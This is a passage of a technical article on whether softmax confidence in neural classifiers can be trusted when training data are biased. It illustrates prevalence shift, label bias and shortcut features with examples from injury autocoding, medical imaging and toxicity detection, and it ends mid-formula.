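# Softmax confidence as a safety signal in neural classifiers trained on biased data

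## Softmax confidence, training bias and the decision to trust an output

A neural classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or short texts, into a fixed set of classes after training on labeled examples. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs one on descriptions of workplace injuries. Its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) gathers more than 200,000 of these descriptions a year (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). The bureau must convert each one into standard codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body and so on before it can count the injuries. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes a registered nurse who strained their lower back while trying to catch a patient. The codes for that record are 29-1141 for the occupation, 1233 for the strain and 322 for the lower back.

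Until 2014 people did all of this coding. Now, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a trained model estimates the best code for each description, and the bureau assigns that code if the model's confidence exceeds a preset threshold. Otherwise a person picks the code. In 2014 the model assigned 26% of occupation codes and no other kind of code; for survey years 2021–22 it assigned about 92% of all codes. The bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives shares of 72% to 89% for survey year 2023, depending on the kind of code. The shares for all five kinds of injury code fell that year, when the bureau moved to a new edition of its injury classification and had to convert its training data.

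A wrong code here distorts a statistical table, but the same arrangement also appears where mistakes do more harm. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe a car that relies more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, list unreliable confidence among the hazards of neural networks in automated driving.

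### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the number for class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a simplified injury coder has three classes (strain, bruise and fracture) and computes logits of 4, 2 and 1 for the nurse's record. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844 for strain, 0.114 for bruise and 0.042 for fracture, so the coder predicts strain. Softmax confidence is the highest class probability for an input, here 0.844. Researchers also call it maximum softmax probability or softmax response.

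Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 104, 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. Because the function is exponential, a modest change in a logit can change the confidence substantially. For example, raising the logit for strain from 4 to 6 increases the confidence from 0.844 to 0.976. The probabilities must add up to 1, so even if a record described hearing loss, which fits none of the three classes, softmax would still divide all the probability among strain, bruise and fracture.

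The logits depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, or negative log likelihood, which for one example is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The loss for the nurse's record is 0.17 if the label is "strain" and 3.17 if it is "fracture". In the second case, training will change the weights strongly to favour "fracture", whether or not that label is correct. Training can also reduce the loss on an example that the network already classifies correctly. For instance, raising the probability of the recorded label from 0.844 to 0.976 lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. Measure trained the injury network this way on 1.2 million records that the bureau had already coded, and used another 100,000 to decide when to stop.

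Training with cross-entropy makes softmax outputs more than arbitrary scores. Guo and colleagues note that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities match the true distribution of labels given the input. Here "true" refers to the training distribution, the population of inputs and labels from which the training data were in effect drawn. A network that reached the minimum would give the right probabilities for that population, but the loss does not account for any other.

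Softmax confidence is therefore a model-intrinsic signal, computed from the same weights, learned from the same data, as the prediction it is supposed to support. In the example, the same logits produce both the prediction "strain" and its confidence of 0.844. If faulty data had raised the logit for a wrong class, they would have produced the wrong prediction and also raised its confidence. Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the decision to accept or withhold a prediction typically derives from the classifier's own behaviour.

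The injury survey also provides an example of a signal from outside the network. For survey year 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and numerous. This rule ignored the network's confidence and relied on something the staff knew that the older training records could not contain. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure recommends another outside check, which is to hold back a sample of cases and keep reassessing the automatic coder on them.

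### A probability, an order, or a reason to act

People who read "0.844" next to a prediction may want a true probability, a way to rank predictions by safety, or guidance on what to do.

Calibration concerns the number as a probability. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual accuracy: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true label and $S$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

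$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A calibrated classifier can be uncertain. Measure mentions workers with the job title "firefighter/paramedic", for whom the classification has separate firefighter and paramedic codes. If the correct code were firefighter for half of these workers and paramedic for the rest, and nothing in the records distinguished them, a confidence of 0.5 would be exactly right. Calibration is also defined as an average over all predictions made at a given confidence, so accuracy on some kinds of case may be much lower than that average.

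Ranking is how well a score places correct predictions above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect order, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed ranking predictions by softmax confidence as a baseline for detecting errors. They warned that the confidence value can mislead when read in isolation.

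A score can have either property without the other. Take ten predictions, of which eight are right and two are wrong, and two invented ways of scoring them:

| | Eight correct predictions | Two wrong predictions | Calibrated? | Good ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.80 each | 0.80 each | Yes: at 0.80, 8 of 10 are right | No: all ten are tied |
| Score B | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | No: at 0.95, none is right | Yes: every correct prediction comes first |

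Score A's average matches the classifier's accuracy, but the score doesn't help find the two errors. Score B is far too high for both errors, yet a threshold of 0.97 separates them from the eight correct predictions. Someone who takes Score B at face value and accepts every prediction above 0.90 accepts both errors as well.

The two defects need different repairs. Replacing 0.99 by 1 and 0.95 by 0 would calibrate score B perfectly without changing the order. No relabelling can make score A separate right predictions from wrong ones, because any rule that changes 0.80 changes it for both alike. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make the general point in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that if a correction to the confidence preserves the order, a system that accepts the top 70% of cases accepts the same cases as before. A system that keeps its threshold at 0.90 may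 accept more or fewer. Better calibration therefore need not improve selection, because, as *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) notes, ranking measures depend on the relative values of the scores, not their absolute values.

Neither property is enough to decide whether to act on a prediction, because that also depends on how much harm an error would do. The classic decision rule was published by C. K. Chow in 1957. In Rabanser's version, a correct prediction has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and withholding the prediction has a fixed loss $c$. If $p$ is the probability that the prediction is right, accepting it has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so the rule accepts it when $p$ is at least $1 - c$. If a wrong injury code does ten times as much harm as handing the record to a person, $c$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.90. If it does fifty times as much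 harm, the threshold is 0.98. The same network's prediction at 0.95 would be accepted in the first case but withheld in the second.

The $p$ in this calculation is the real probability for the case at hand. Using softmax confidence instead is an extra assumption, and it causes most of the problems with automatic acceptance. The loss assigned to withholding an output should also account for human error. Oh reports that two experts who code the same injury description agree only about 70% of the time.

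Selective classification is the general name for the practice: accept the predictions whose confidence passes a threshold, and withhold or hand over the rest. With a classifier $h$, a confidence score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$ (the lowest score that the system accepts), the output for an input $x$ is

$$\begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau, \\ \text{no prediction} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

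Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system gives a prediction. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct predictions tend to rank above wrong ones in confidence, raises the accuracy of the remaining predictions. A confident error is a wrong prediction whose confidence passes the threshold. These errors matter most in a system like the bureau's, because no person looks at the record before the code goes into the data.

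To choose $\tau$, the procedure in Measure's slides tries every threshold between 0 and 100%, using the automatic code above it and the human code below it. It selects the threshold that gives the best overall quality, judged against a gold standard coded by a panel of experts. This method is sensible and takes human error into account, but the choice depends on the cases in the gold standard. The one Measure described in 2017 consisted of 1,000 records from survey year 2011, and a threshold that suits those records will suit later ones only to the extent that the later ones resemble them.

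### Training bias

The deployment distribution consists of the cases that a classifier meets in use, together with their true labels. Training bias is any systematic difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. It includes differences that lead to unfair treatment of some group of people, which the word "bias" often suggests, as well as differences that don't. Training bias is also distinct from poor learning. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that even a "perfect" model, one that makes no errors on its biased training data, would reproduce the bias and would also make no errors on validation data from the same source.

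Training bias takes four main forms:

- Wrong class frequencies: the classes occur in different proportions in the training data and in use. In US private industry, figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that respiratory conditions made up about 8% of the illnesses employers reported in 2019 and about 79% in 2020.
- Biased labels: the recorded labels depart from the true ones in a systematic way. Jones and Glocker describe a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports and does so less well for reports in some languages than in others.
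- Shortcuts: a feature predicts the label in the training data but is not a reliable sign of it in use. A classifier trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts may go by the background, an example that *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses; on chest X-rays, a drain that doctors inserted to treat a collapsed lung can play the part of the grass.
- Missing kinds of input: the classifier meets cases of a kind that the training data do not contain. Descriptions of COVID-19 infections reached the injury survey in 2020, after years of records without any.

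One event can cause several of these at once, as the pandemic did for the bureau. Other authors divide the field differently. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) has three main categories, selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift, and no main category for biased labels. Keeping biased labels separate is useful in practice because test labels often come from the same process as training labels, so a test can count a wrong prediction as correct when the test label contains the same mistake. Willers and colleagues treat dependence on labelling quality as a separate safety concern partly because poor labels can make test results misleading.

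Bias seldom affects all cases equally, and dividing the cases into groups shows where it falls. A group is a set of cases that share a feature, or a combination of feature and label. The cow and camel pictures form four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes a majority group, in which the misleading feature points to the right label, from a minority group, in which it points to the wrong one. A cow on sand belongs to the minority group. Minority cases may be so rare in the training data that a classifier can get nearly all of them wrong and still have an excellent overall score.

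Calibration and ranking depend on both the classifier and the population of cases. A developer can measure them accurately for data that resemble the training data. But someone deciding whether to accept an output needs to know how likely a prediction is to be correct in the deployment distribution when its confidence passes the threshold. Where the stakes differ, they need that probability within each group. The network computes its confidence without access to the deployment distribution. When does high confidence justify relying on the output?

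## Why softmax confidence reflects class frequencies and labels in the training data

A short proof shows why cross-entropy is lowest when a network's outputs match the training distribution, and where training bias enters those outputs.

### The output with the lowest loss

Take one input $x$ and imagine all the cases in the training distribution that look exactly like it. They may carry different labels. Let $r_k$ be the share of them with label $k$. If the network outputs $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for this input, its loss on a case with label $k$ is $-\ln p_k$, so its average loss over all these cases is

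$$L(p) = -\sum_k r_k \ln p_k.$$

Now compare this with the loss of a network that outputs the label shares themselves:

$$L(p) - L(r) = -\sum_k r_k \ln \frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

where the sum runs over the labels that occur. The logarithm obeys $\ln u \le u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = p_k / r_k$ gives

$$L(p) - L(r) \;\ge\; -\sum_k r_k \left(\frac{p_k}{r_k} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_k p_k \;\ge\; 0.$$

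The average loss is lowest only when $p = r$. Suppose that 70% of the training records for a "firefighter/paramedic" description have the firefighter code and 30% have the paramedic code. An output of 0.7 for firefighter has an average loss of 0.611. The loss rises to 0.765 for an overconfident output of 0.9 and to 0.693 for an underconfident output of 0.5.

The derivative of the average loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - r_k$, the softmax output minus the label share. Training therefore lowers the logit when the output exceeds the label share and raises it when the output is lower, and the derivative is zero only when the two are equal.

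Nothing in this calculation refers to the deployment distribution, or to whether the recorded labels are true. Bayes' rule splits the label share into its parts:

$$r_k = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid k)\, P_{\text{train}}(k)}{\sum_j P_{\text{train}}(x \mid j)\, P_{\text{train}}(j)}.$$

The probability of label $k$ given an input in the training distribution, $r$, depends on how often $k$ occurs and what the inputs with that label look like. The training loss is still minimized at $r$ if class frequencies change after training or the annotators were wrong. Where $r$ is wrong for deployment, better training therefore doesn't help, because a larger network, a longer run or more data from the same source brings the output closer to $r$.

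### Networks that stop short of the minimum

One objection is that real networks never reach this minimum, because they would need the right label shares for every possible input, and most inputs occur once in the training data or not at all. A low loss doesn't guarantee calibration either. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple model whose logit is a straight-line function of the input. Inputs of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated.

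Their main result replaces the unreachable minimum with a much weaker condition. Take a network for two classes and leave it as it is, but attach a simple adjustment to the end that looks only at the logit $t$ and changes it to $t + \eta(t)$. The adjustment $\eta$ must vary gently (it may not change by more than $t$ does) and may not move any logit by more than 4. Let $G$ be the largest amount by which any such adjustment could lower the expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

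$$\text{smooth calibration error} \le \sqrt{G/2}.$$

The smooth calibration error is the average, over all cases, of the difference between the label (0 or 1) and the output, multiplied by a weight that varies gently with the output. The weights are chosen to make this average as large as possible. The error is zero only when calibration is perfect. If no adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.02, the error is at most 0.1, and if none can lower it by more than 0.0002, the error is at most 0.01. Conversely, a simple adjustment can always lower the loss of a badly calibrated network.

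If adjusting a deep network's outputs would reduce its loss, training will probably find that adjustment, since a few extra layers could compute it. Logistic regression has no such layers. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of why many modern networks are well calibrated, not as a proof that a given one will be. They also note that the relevant loss is the loss on the whole population, not on the training sample. A network that memorises a small training set can have almost no training loss and still have much room for improvement on new cases. They use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated.

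The objection is partly right, because a real network need not give the right probability for each input. Its outputs need only be right on average among cases with the same output. But the theorem applies to the population over which the training loss is computed, and this kind of calibration requires the average output for a class to equal that class's share of the population. If half of the training images show a disease, the average output for "disease" will be close to 50% on similar images. The network has no information that only one in a hundred patients at the next clinic has the disease.

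### Correcting for a changed prevalence

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out in odds, the probability of a class divided by the probability of its absence. For a disease $d$ and healthy patients $h$, Bayes' rule becomes

$$\frac{P(d \mid x)}{P(h \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid d)}{P(x \mid h)} \times \frac{P(d)}{P(h)}.$$

The first factor on the right says how much more typical the image is of the disease than of health. If this stays the same in use, only the second factor changes. With training prevalence $\pi$ and deployment prevalence $\pi'$, the corrected odds are

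$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in training} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a network trained on balanced classes outputs 95% for disease, and the true prevalence is 1%. An output of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds of disease before seeing the image were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 99 in use, so the corrected odds are 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, and a certain kind of image comes from 19% of the sick patients and 1% of the healthy ones. That gives 19 images from sick patients and 99 from healthy ones. A network trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients should score "disease" at 95% for these images. A system that accepts predictions with at least 90% confidence would then accept all 118, and 99 of them would be wrong. For a "disease" prediction to be 90% likely to be right at this prevalence,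 the network would have to output about 99.9%.

For the common class, the confidence is too low. When the classifier outputs 90% for "healthy", the real probability is 99.9%, yet a threshold of 0.95 would withhold that prediction while accepting the "disease" prediction that is right 16% of the time. A change in prevalence can therefore disrupt the ranking of predictions as well as their calibration. Confidence still ranks "disease" predictions correctly against each other, but not against predictions of other classes.

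With more than two classes, the correction multiplies the output for each class $k$ by $w_k$, the class's prevalence in use divided by its prevalence in training, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) derives this form from Bayes' rule. It is equivalent to adding $\ln w_k$ to the logit of each class.

### Thirty medical tasks

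Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) studied how much this matters in practice in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They collected 30 public medical classification tasks with two to eight classes, including X-rays, magnetic resonance images, endoscopy and microscopy. For each task, they trained a network and set aside 30% of the images to simulate deployment. From these images they drew deployment sets in which the most common class was 1 to 10 times as frequent as the rarest, and compared them with a class-balanced test set from the development data.

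Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, even after temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. If two classes have equal logits, softmax gives each 50%, and dividing both logits by the same number doesn't change that. But if one class is ten times as common as the other and the image favours neither, the rarer class should get 1/11, or about 9%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it can't add a different constant to each logit.

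Affine scaling, which divides the logits by one number and then adds a separate constant for each class, can correct for a change in class frequencies. Godau and colleagues fitted these numbers on held-out development images, weighting each image's loss by the $w_k$ of its class. For a shift from 50% disease to 1%, an image with the disease would get a weight of 0.02 and a healthy one a weight of 1.98. The method kept calibration error close to zero across the whole range of imbalance, even when they changed the deployment prevalences slightly to imitate imperfect estimates.

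Recalibration also improved decisions. On the 24 two-class tasks, it reduced errors by an average of 25%, measured by expected cost with all errors weighted equally. Decision thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to other prevalences. Recalibration requires an estimate of how common each class is at the new clinic, which may come from medical records or epidemiological research, but it doesn't require labelled images from that clinic. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 publications using the same data explicitly mentioned recalibration.

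These results depend on the assumption that each class looks the same in training and in use, $P_{\text{train}}(x \mid k) = P_{\text{use}}(x \mid k)$. Godau and colleagues drew their deployment images from the same collections as the training images, so the assumption held by construction in their experiments. It is most plausible where the class causes the input, as a disease causes a visible change in an image. It fails if the new clinic has a different scanner or sees the disease at an earlier stage. It failed badly in the 2020 injury survey, when COVID-19 changed both the class frequencies and what the records described, so correcting for frequency alone would have been wrong. A prevalence that is right for the whole population may also be wrong within a group that shares a shortcut.

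When the new prevalence is unknown, a standard method called expectation–maximisation (EM) can estimate it from unlabelled cases. EM starts with a guess, corrects every output to match it, averages the corrected outputs to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate stabilises. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere instead start with the classes of the most confident predictions and work down through the less confident ones, which gave better estimates than EM on two standard image datasets. Both methods need a classifier that is already fairly accurate and, to different degrees, calibrated. The second also assumes that highly confident predictions are almost all correct, which a safety argument would have to establish first.

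A few labelled cases from the new setting make the correction safer. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) shows that, for two classes, recalibrating on plentiful old data and then transferring the result reduces the number of new labels needed. The number needed to bring the remaining squared error below $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$ when recalibrating from scratch. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means 100 labels instead of 1,000, up to constant factors.

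### Language models with no known training prevalence

All of these corrections start from the class frequencies in the training data. A general-purpose language model that chooses among labels in a prompt has no such frequencies, because it wasn't trained on that task, but it still favours some labels over others. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities that open language models give to the possible answers and found that the models favour "Yes" over "No" and earlier letters over later ones, whatever the input.

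In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) infer the missing number from the model's average output over a set of unlabelled examples, which they call the "implicit prior". They tested the idea on several open models and on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities over options supplied by the caller. In a set of financial news sentences, 59.5% were neutral, but Jev's average probability for "neutral" was 41.0%. In a set of social media posts, 30.9% were hate speech, but Jev and two similar models gave that label average probabilities between 44% and 58%.

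Iqbal and colleagues then resampled the test data to change the class frequencies and ran EM with the implicit prior as its starting point. Jev's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell by 2.7 percentage points on the financial sentences and by 1.8 on the hate speech data. Using the true class frequencies instead of the implicit prior increased the error. On the financial sentences, the error was 0.107 with no correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true frequencies. The correction has to divide out the class frequencies built into the model's outputs, and these differ from the true frequencies when the model favours one label.

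EM's gains are small compared with the error that existed before any shift. On the hate speech data, EM alone reduced Jev's average error under shift from 0.271 to 0.254, whereas recalibrating with labelled examples and then applying EM reduced it to 0.071. Averaged over many moderate shifts, the change in class frequencies mattered less than this existing miscalibration, but some shifts had severe effects. With a threshold set to accept 80% of predictions, one shift raised the share of errors among Jev's accepted predictions on the hate speech data by 22 percentage points.

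The AnyJev software uses a related correction, dividing each output by a power of the model's average output for that label. If a model answers "healthy" 99% of the time, unlabelled data cannot show whether it is biased towards the word or 99% of the patients are healthy. Dividing by the average treats the two cases alike, and the AnyJev report notes that accuracy falls when the true class shares are extreme. On a task with twenty kinds of banking request, this correction and another for the order of the options together reduced calibration error only from 0.251 to 0.223. A temperature fitted on labelled examples brought it to 0.088.

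### When the labels themselves are wrong

A hospital can look up how common a disease is. Systematic errors in the labels are harder to correct, because the training data contain no sign of them. Let $p$ now stand for the true probability that a case with input $x$ belongs to the positive class, such as "disease". Let $a$ be the rate of missed positives, the share of truly positive cases that the annotators labelled negative, and let $b$ be the rate of false positives, the share of truly negative cases that they labelled positive. A positive label can come about in two ways. Either the case is positive and the annotators caught it, with probability $(1-a)p$, or it is negative and they marked it positive by mistake, with probability $b(1-p)$. The probability of a positive label is the sum:

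$$q = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs $q$, the probability that a patient is labeled as having the disease, rather than $p$, the probability that the patient has it. Suppose annotators missed 80% of the true cases in some group of patients, so $a = 0.8$. For a patient in this group who certainly has the disease, $p = 1$ and $q = 0.2$, so a perfectly trained network gives 80% confidence to "no disease".

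That would not pass a threshold of 0.90, but less clear-cut cases would. For a patient who is as likely as not to have the disease, $p$ is 0.5. If the annotators made no false positives, $q$ is then 0.1, and the network gives 90% confidence to "no disease". More training or test labels from the same process would only agree with the 90% figure.

Random label errors do less damage. If annotators mislabel 10% of cases in each class at random, a case that is certainly positive gets $q = 0.9$, which lowers the confidence but leaves the prediction right. Such a case ends up in the wrong class only if annotators mislabeled more than half of the cases like it. That is unlikely across a whole dataset but quite possible within one group.

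Differences in error rates between groups also disturb the ranking of cases. Within a group, $q$ rises with $p$ as long as $a + b$ is below 1, so the cases most likely to be positive still rank highest. Across groups, a less likely case can rank higher. For example, a patient with a 30% chance of disease from a group with accurate labels gets an output of 0.3, while the patient who certainly has the disease gets 0.2. Anyone who knew the error rates could recover $p$ separately for each group with $p = (q - b)/(1 - a - b)$. But estimating $a$ and $b$ requires either another source of truth to compare the labels with or assumptions about how the errors arose.

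Medical records can contain such errors even when no one has misjudged a patient. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how datasets often record untested patients as negative. If doctors test some groups less often than others at the same level of risk, more of the true cases in those groups are recorded as healthy. If only one in five true cases in a group gets a test, $a$ in the formula is at least 0.8 for that group. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes a training method that explicitly models the decision to test to counterbalance the bias.

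### Dialect in toxicity data

The best-documented case of label bias between groups concerns African American English and software that detects offensive language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied a widely used set of about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Tweets in African American English were much more likely to carry the "offensive" label (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers then trained a softmax classifier on these labels with cross-entropy loss.

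Among test tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible only if at most about 12% of the tweets in that dialect had a label other than "offensive". Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served users of that dialect better.

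On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the classifier also gave "offensive" a higher average probability for African American English (38.7%) than for white-aligned English (18.5%). Reading this gap as bias assumes that people who write in one dialect are not more offensive on average than people who write in the other, as Sap and colleagues state.

Those numbers alone don't prove that the labels were at fault, because the dataset's creators found the tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, which could have produced an unrepresentative sample of the dialect. In a second experiment, Sap and colleagues tested the labeling directly by asking new workers whether tweets could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when workers saw only the text and 0.44 when they were also told the likely dialect. Since the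 tweets were the same, part of the higher rating came from workers not knowing the likely dialect.

Annotators' beliefs also affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such annotators would raise $b$ for posts by Black authors and $a$ for anti-Black posts.

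In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups from members of the group concerned and from outsiders. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. If the members' view counts as the truth, the outsiders' "missed harm" corresponds to $a$ and their "amplified harm" to $b$. Amplified harm was more common for posts about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, while missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. One correction for the whole dataset would therefore make some groups' labels worse. Members of the same group also often disagreed with each other, so treating their view as the truth is a simplification.

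The problem persists in systems newer than the classifiers of 2019. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) compared the decisions of four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models with community members' judgements of 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that the targeted community has partly reclaimed. None of the eight agreed reliably with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving the models explicit definitions of reclaimed use changed their explanations more than their decisions. Chance and Chang did not examine the systems' training data, so biased labels are only one possible cause.

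## How a misleading feature produces confident errors

A shortcut distorts confidence much as a wrong class frequency does, except that the size and direction of the error differ between groups. A well-studied example is the detection of collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, on chest X-rays. In this condition, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. In many X-ray collections, the disease is therefore more common among patients with a drain than among those without. A network trained on such a collection can lower its loss by detecting the tube, although the tube is a sign of treatment. The cases it misses are then mostly untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

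### A collapsed lung without a drain

Consider a patient who has a collapsed lung and no drain. Suppose their lungs have an appearance that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, so the image favours disease 3 to 1. Let $v$ be the appearance of the lungs and $g$ the drain status (present or absent). If $v$ and $g$ are independent given the disease, Bayes' rule gives

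$$\frac{P(d \mid v, g)}{P(h \mid v, g)} = \frac{P(v \mid d)}{P(v \mid h)} \times \frac{P(d \mid g)}{P(h \mid g)}.$$

The first factor on the right is 3. The second is the odds of disease among training patients without a drain, before anyone looks at the lungs. The same lungs produce very different outputs depending on that second factor:

| Prevalence among undrained training patients | Odds before the image | Odds after the image | Probability of disease | Prediction and softmax confidence |
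|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | Disease, 75% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | Healthy, 75% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 3 to 19 | 14% | Healthy, 86% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 3% | Healthy, 97% |

Softmax confidence is the probability the network assigns to the class it predicts, so it can be high when the probability of disease is low. In the last row, the network gives disease a probability of only 3%, so it predicts "healthy" with 97% confidence. A network that underestimates disease risk can therefore make a confident error. At a prevalence of 1%, the evidence in the image would have to favour disease by more than 11 to 1 to bring confidence in "healthy" below 90%, and by more than 99 to 1 to change the prediction.

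The independence assumption means that lungs with and without a drain look the same on average among patients with the disease, and also among healthy patients. This is only roughly true. A drain helps the lung re-expand, so a treated lung may look closer to normal.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give the general form of this calculation for any shortcut. In logarithms, the shortcut adds a constant:

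$$\ln \frac{P(d \mid v, g)}{P(h \mid v, g)} = \ln \frac{P(d \mid v)}{P(h \mid v)} + \lambda(g), \qquad \lambda(g) = \ln \frac{P(g \mid d)}{P(g \mid h)}.$$

Suppose half of the training patients have the disease, and 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have a drain. Then 10% of patients without a drain have the disease, as in the second row of the table. The lungs contribute $\ln 3 = 1.1$ and the missing drain contributes $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$. The sum of −1.1 corresponds to a 25% probability of disease.

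Suppose the network ignores the drain at first and gives lungs of this kind a 75% probability of disease. Only 25% of training patients with such lungs and no drain have the disease, so training lowers the disease logit for images without a drain until the predicted probability for these patients reaches 25%.

### Ordinary training calibrates each group separately

Any network that fits its training distribution closely will behave this way if it can detect the drain. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a general version of this for classifiers with two classes. They showed that ordinary training, without any constraint concerning groups such as gender or race, satisfies a notion of fairness called calibration within groups. In this example, about 25% of the patients without drains who receive a disease output of 25% have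 the disease, and the same holds for patients with drains.

Let the calibration gap be the average difference between the output and the true share of positive cases, among cases with the same output and in the same group. Liu and colleagues bound it by the excess risk, which is the network's expected loss $L(f)$ minus the loss $L^*$ of an ideal predictor that knows both the input and the group:

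$$\text{calibration gap} \le 4 \sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{\kappa}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the loss function and is 2 for cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so an excess risk of 0.0002 guarantees a gap of at most 0.04. For a group that makes up a share $w$ of the population, the bound is $2\sqrt{(L(f) - L^*)/(w\kappa)}$. The guarantee is weakest for rare groups. With the same excess risk, a group that makes up 1% of cases could have a gap of up to 0.2.

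Liu and colleagues name three conditions for a small excess risk. The type of model must be flexible enough, there must be enough training data, and the group must be at least approximately predictable from the input. A drain that shows on the X-ray meets the third condition. Deleting a "drain" column from the patient records would make no difference, since the network can detect the drain in the image. When Liu and colleagues used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, their model was well calibrated by race and gender, and only slightly less so without the group variable.

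The same paper proves that this calibration has a cost. When prevalence differs between groups, people with the same true condition must receive different average outputs depending on their group. The size of this difference, measured as an average distance from the common mean, is at least

$$C \times Q - 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{\kappa}}.$$

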